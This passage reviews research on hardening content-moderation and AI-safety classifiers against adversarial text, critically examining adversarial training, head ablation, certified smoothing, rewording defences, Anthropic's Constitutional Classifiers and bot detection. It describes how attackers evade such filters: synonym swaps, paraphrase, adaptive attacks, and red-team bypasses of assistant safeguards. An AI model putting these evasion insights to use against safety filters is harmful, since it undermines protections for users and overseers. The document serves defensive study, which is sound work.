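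When a text and an image were each harmless alone but harmful together, the models still caught only 39% on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) caught 71%, and GuardReasoner-Omni, a specialised filter, caught 73%. But GuardReasoner-Omni also flagged 37% of harmless spoken questions, compared with 3% for Gemini. A small version of the Qwen model caught 69% of the harmful combinations but flagged 93% of harmless questions about images, which would make it useless on a real service.

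## Hardening a text filter

Spell-checkers and classifiers that read characters or bytes help with odd spelling, but they do little against synonyms and rewritten sentences. Researchers have therefore tried training filters on attacks, disabling parts of a trained model, rewording each message before scoring it, and using evidence from outside the message. Most of the studies didn't test their defences against adaptive attacks.

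### Training on altered messages

In adversarial training, a developer attacks her own classifier, adds the altered messages to the training data with their correct labels, and trains again. In its simplest form, the training minimises

error(f(x), y) + error(f(x′), y)

where x is the original message, x′ the altered one, and y the label that both should have. If an automatic edit turns an insult into a compliment, the label y is wrong for x′, and the classifier learns to flag compliments.

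Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024), in *TaeBench*, tried to remove such mistakes. Zhu and colleagues presented the work at the NAACL language-processing conference in 2025. They ran 25 versions of six published attacks, including TextFooler, on toxic Wikipedia comments and offensive tweets. The attacks changed letters, swapped words or did both, and the targets were three classifiers that the team had trained. One swap turned "incompetent" officials into "capable" ones and kept the toxic label. The researchers filtered the results in four steps and had people check 200 examples after each step:

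| Step | Examples left | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Remove duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Remove poor grammar | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Remove unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Remove text that models judge harmless | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Only 28% of the examples were kept, but more than two thirds of those removed were duplicates, so the published attacks are better than that figure suggests. The last step kept a text only if two other models agreed that it was toxic. Judging by the human checks, about three quarters of the 137,000 texts removed in this step were toxic. This step probably discarded many of the examples that are hardest for models to recognise, which would have been valuable for training.

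Zhu and colleagues then retrained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and Detoxify, the open toxicity classifier. In each cell, the first figure is for DistilBERT and the second for Detoxify:

| Added to the ordinary training data | Altered toxic comments missed | Altered harmless comments flagged | F1 on unaltered comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% / 54% | 56% / 2% | 0.81 / 0.84 |
| Unfiltered examples | 17% / 23% | 76% / 24% | 0.79 / 0.83 |
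| TaeBench | 15% / 23% | 75% / 23% | 0.80 / 0.83 |
| TaeBench and altered harmless comments | 13% / 23% | 66% / 21% | 0.82 / 0.83 |
| The same, with the harmless ones repeated for balance | 16% / 23% | 53% / 4% | 0.82 / 0.82 |

Retraining on TaeBench made both classifiers miss far fewer toxic comments and lowered their F1 on ordinary text by only about one point. But it also made them flag far more of the altered harmless comments, apparently because they had learned to treat signs of alteration as signs of toxicity. Including enough altered harmless comments in the training data mostly solved this for Detoxify. DistilBERT still flagged more than half of the altered harmless comments, though the researchers had built many of them to fool a DistilBERT model.

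Unfiltered examples worked nearly as well for training as an equal number of filtered ones. Filtering is more useful for testing, where letting through a compliment mislabelled as toxic would count as a miss. In such a test, OpenAI's moderation service missed 22% of the altered toxic Wikipedia comments. NeMo Guardrails, a filter running on GPT-3.5, missed 9% but flagged 60% of the altered harmless comments, compared with 33% for OpenAI's service.

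Zhu and colleagues tested their retrained classifiers on new comments, but produced them with the same 25 attack versions used in retraining, and did not attack the retrained classifiers again. Their test therefore doesn't show that retraining helps against unseen attacks, as they say it does. Training on ordinary moderation data is no substitute, since it hardly helped three small models with EvoHarmBench's rewritten posts.

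### Switching off part of the model

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for the parts of a classifier that an attack exploits. BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A head determines how much each word's internal vector draws on the other words. The researchers set the output of each of the 144 heads to zero, one at a time, and checked whether the classifier made smaller errors on altered texts. They then switched off the two heads whose removal helped most, which required no retraining.

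They compared this with two kinds of retraining. Augmentation adds altered texts to the training data, as Zhu and colleagues did. The other method, FGM, shifts the internal word vectors along the gradient during training instead of changing any words. The tests used BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on Jigsaw's collection of online comments and on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups written by GPT-3. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered text, then on altered text:

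| Model and data | No defence | Two heads off | FGM | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% / 0% | 94.7% / 66% | 95.0% / 43% | 88.7% / 66% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% / 0% | 93.9% / 73% | 94.9% / 69% | 83.6% / 59% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% / 0.2% | 81.4% / 29% | 83.2% / 35% | 82.9% / 45% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% / 0% | 85.5% / 30% | 86.9% / 39% | 86.5% / 59% |

The baseline is about 0% because the researchers measured each undefended model's accuracy only on texts that had already fooled it. They attacked 7,400 texts for each model and discarded those on which the attack failed. On Jigsaw, the attack fooled BERT on 68% of the texts and RoBERTa on 33%. Over all the attacked comments, the undefended models would have been right about 27% and 62% of the time. The selection also makes any repair look more effective than it is, because many of the chosen texts may lie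 only just on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary, where even a small change to the model would correct some of them.

The mix of comments is a more serious problem. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments were toxic, and the attack fooled BERT on 5,026, so at least 88% of BERT's errors were harmless comments it flagged as toxic. A program that called every comment harmless would catch no abuse, yet it would score at least 88% on those altered comments and 92% on the original 7,400. If the comparison used the same mix, this program would also beat the repaired BERT on altered text.

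Switching off the heads seems to make the model more likely to label comments non-toxic. Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that on Jigsaw, the most important head they removed mainly served to recognise toxic text. For RoBERTa, switching off two heads lowered accuracy by less than two points when 10% of the comments were toxic, but by 37 points when 90% were. The loss on unaltered comments in the table is therefore small because few of them were toxic. The 66% is poor evidence that the repaired BERT would catch more disguised insults.

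Augmentation did best on ToxiGen, where about half of the statements were toxic before the attack, and it caused no loss on unaltered text. The researchers attribute the reversal to the Jigsaw classifier relying heavily on a single head, while the ToxiGen classifier relies on many. Their measurements support that description of the classifiers, but the different mix of toxic and harmless texts could also explain part of the reversal.

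The FGM figures come from the best of ten rounds of training. On Jigsaw, BERT's accuracy on altered comments fell from 43% to 11% after one more round.

Heads chosen using half of the altered texts worked equally well on the other half, so the result doesn't depend on particular examples. But the researchers didn't attack the repaired models, and an attacker who knows the parameters can switch off the same heads and compute new gradients.

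### Guarantees against word swaps

A certified filter has a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change its decision. The usual method is a version of the smoothing and voting that Olivier and Raj applied to speech. It makes random copies of the text by hiding words or replacing them with synonyms.

Suppose that each copy of a 20-word message shows two random words and hides the other 18, and that the classifier judges 85% of the copies harmful. An attacker now replaces three words. A copy that hides all three is identical to a copy of the original message, so the attack can affect only the copies that show at least one of them:

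harmful share after the attack ≥ harmful share before − chance that a copy shows a changed word

With three changed words, that chance is 28%, so at least 57% of the copies still count as harmful and the vote stays the same whichever three words the attacker picks. With four changed words, the chance is 37% and the harmful share could fall to 48%, which is less than half, so the guarantee no longer holds. A real filter has to estimate the 85% from a limited number of copies, so it uses a cautious lower estimate and may guarantee the result against fewer changed words.

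The protection reduces accuracy, because a classifier given only two words in twenty will often misclassify the text. Hiding fewer words makes the text easier to classify but weakens the guarantee, since a changed word then appears in more of the copies. If the copies use synonyms instead, the guarantee covers only the replacements in the filter's synonym table.

None of this extends to free paraphrase. The proof relies on counting the positions where two messages have different words, but a paraphrase can change almost every word, the word order and the length. "He is a fool" and "Nobody would accuse him of thinking" make much the same point with no words in common. Certifying a filter against all paraphrases would require defining the set of all texts with the same meaning, which a synonym table cannot do.

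Chai and colleagues object that random copies treat all words alike, while attackers choose the words that most influence the decision. The guarantee covers the worst choice of words, but random copies may still be a weak defence against attacks that exceed the guarantee's limit. In their tests on a Twitter rumour detector, random synonyms lowered the success rate of the most effective attack only from 75% to 61%.

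### Rewording a message before judging it

The defence that Chai and colleagues propose in their 2025 paper on detecting harmful content uses a language model to reword each incoming message in several ways. A classifier scores the original and all the rewordings, and the filter averages the scores. Even if an attacker has found a wording that the classifier misjudges, the classifier will probably do better on other wordings with the same meaning.

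The paper gives a lower limit for the chance of a correct decision with N rewordings:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1) × δ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the scores, and δ is the distance between their expected value and the threshold. If σ is 0.3, δ is 0.2 and N is 9, the limit is 77.5%. The formula assumes that the scores vary independently and have the same expected value. But an attacker has chosen the original for its misleading score, and a classifier may make the same mistake on several similar rewordings, so more rewordings may help less than the formula predicts.

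Chai and colleagues tested the idea with four attacks on the rumour classifier, which was based on BERT. The table shows the share of altered texts that got a wrong decision:

| Defence | Misspellings | Synonyms | TREPAT's rewriting | Mixed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
| Adversarial training | 51% | 49% | 40% | 63% |
| A language model cleans up the text | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% |
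| Average over rewordings | 16% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| Average over rewordings and five classifiers | 12% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

Most of the improvement comes from having a language model process the text at all. Averaging over several rewordings did only slightly better than a single clean-up, and it did worse against TREPAT, an attack that also rewrites text with a language model. Using five classifiers helped against all four attacks.

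The finished detector also learns how much weight to give each score, and both the classifiers and the weights are trained on altered messages. An attack not used in training fooled it 13% of the time, compared with about 15% for the best rival methods. Using only BERT instead of five classifiers raised the rate to 31%. Replacing the learned weights with simpler schemes raised it from 13% to between 15% and 16%, so combining classifiers matters much more than learning the weights.

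The researchers assume that attackers know how the detector works, but they used standard attacks not designed to get past the rewording step. For the new attack, they describe a single altered test set for all the detectors, so the attack may not have been adapted to each defence. An adaptive attacker could look for abuse that a language model tones down when rewording it, as the models used for TREPAT often did with crude wording.

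These success rates cover only altered messages, so they don't measure how many ordinary posts the detector would wrongly flag. The method also takes a lot of computation. With nine rewordings and five classifiers, one post requires nine generated texts and 50 scores.

### Treating alteration as evidence

*Modeling the Attack* (Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that detects text written by language models rather than abuse. Its method, Perturbation-Invariant Feature Engineering (PIFE), converts a text to a standard form and measures how far the two versions differ. The measurements include the number of character edits, the overlap in vocabulary and the similarity in meaning. The classifier receives these measurements together with the original text, which keeps information that a clean-up would normally discard.

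The team compared PIFE with adversarial training of the same model, ModernBERT. These are the shares of machine-written texts caught, with the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts:

| Attack | Adversarial training | PIFE |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed character edits | 59% | 91% |
| Mixed word edits | 53% | 89% |
| Paraphrase | 51% | 85% |
| Mixed sentence edits | 49% | 83% |

Before adversarial training, ModernBERT caught 94% of unaltered machine texts at the same threshold. The paper doesn't report this figure for PIFE, so it is unknown whether PIFE catches fewer of them.

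The collection had only 1,087 human texts, and the researchers set aside a tenth of them for testing. One per cent of about 109 texts is a single text, so the threshold depends on very few examples. The gain on paraphrases is also hard to explain, because correcting misspellings leaves a measurable difference but a fluent paraphrase contains nothing obvious to correct. Perhaps the classifier learned traces of the particular program that wrote the paraphrases.

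For adversarial training, the team altered only machine-written texts. If they trained PIFE on the same data, it could learn to treat any alteration as a sign of machine writing, and it might then flag text by a person who types carelessly. A moderation filter built this way might also flag the TikTok users who disguise harmless words. The researchers leave it to future work to study attacks designed to keep PIFE's measurements low.

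### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters for conversations with an AI assistant. The developers write a "constitution", a list of what is and isn't allowed, and use language models to generate varied examples of both. They train the filters on this synthetic text. When the rules change, they can generate new examples instead of waiting for people to collect and label real ones. The published versions are meant to stop the assistant from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

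The 2025 system used one filter for the user's request and another for the assistant's answer. It increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of exchanges in real traffic. Its developers put it through thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Its filters evaluate each answer together with the request, because an answer that looks harmless by itself may be harmful in context. To save computing power, a lightweight filter checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger filter. False alarms from the first filter are acceptable because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

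In the final version, the first-stage filter is a linear probe, which needs little compute because it uses the internal vectors that the assistant already computes while producing its answer. The probe calculates a weighted sum of each vector's entries and converts it into a probability of harm. In training, the researchers average the sums over neighbouring tokens so that one unusual token can't make a whole conversation look harmful. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

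In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Its filters cost 40 times less to run than the team's first filter to read requests and answers together. That first filter cost about 50% more than the 2025 design, so the final filters cost about 27 times less than the 2025 design. Part of the saving comes from newer models and other engineering improvements.

The red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions with a single method. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. These are the results for three earlier designs:

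| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One filter for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Cheap filter, then stronger filter | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

The rate halved, but there were so few vulnerabilities that the difference could be due to chance. The final system reportedly did best. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that drew answers to all eight questions with detail comparable to an unprotected model's. However, red-teamers have reported bypasses of these systems.

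The people in these tests could see what the system refused and try something else, which makes the tests more demanding than a fixed collection of altered messages. However, all the figures come from Anthropic, and the task differs from moderating a social network. A red-teamer needs a long, accurate technical answer, which gives the filter plenty of text to judge, whereas an abusive post can be four words long. The probe also uses internal vectors from the model that is writing the text. When a person writes the post, a platform would have to run a language model over it to get comparable vectors.

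### Evidence that rewording can't change

A platform also has information about an account that its owner can't edit, such as its creation date. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested how well such information identifies automated accounts, using 2,432 Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018, 43% of which people had labelled as bots. One classifier used 24 facts about each account, including its age, follower count, posts per day and form of username. Another used 12 simple measurements of the text in a profile description and one post, such as length and number of links.

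Katyal then used a program to make the bots' posts in the test set look more like human ones. It removed extra links, hashtags and mentions, and reduced capital letters and repeated punctuation. The text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the account-history classifier's stayed at 0.981 because none of its 24 measurements depended on the wording of a post.

The program didn't use a language model, so it left vocabulary and phrasing unchanged. In a harsher test, Katyal directly replaced the text measurements with values from human accounts, and the text classifier's AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. But that classifier used only counts of surface features, not the meaning of a post, so these results don't show how well a modern language model would classify the same posts.

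The accounts probably made the task easier too. On average, the bot accounts were almost three years younger than the human accounts, and 46% of the human accounts had a verified badge, compared with about 1% of the bots. Twitter, now X, has since started selling verification, so the badge is a weaker signal today. Katyal had no labels for a second, newer set of 100 accounts and could only check that the highest scores looked plausible.

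At its default threshold, the account-history classifier caught 88% of the bots and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the human accounts. On a platform where one account in twenty is a bot, only about 58% of its flags would be right. It would probably wrongly flag newcomers most often, because their accounts are young and have few followers.

An attacker can't change an account's creation date, but can buy or steal an old account, or create accounts and wait for them to age. Katyal suggests looking for sudden changes in behaviour, such as a quiet hobbyist's account that starts posting coordinated political messages, though he didn't test this. Account history is also weak evidence of what a particular post means, since long-standing users can write threats and new users may quote threats to report them.
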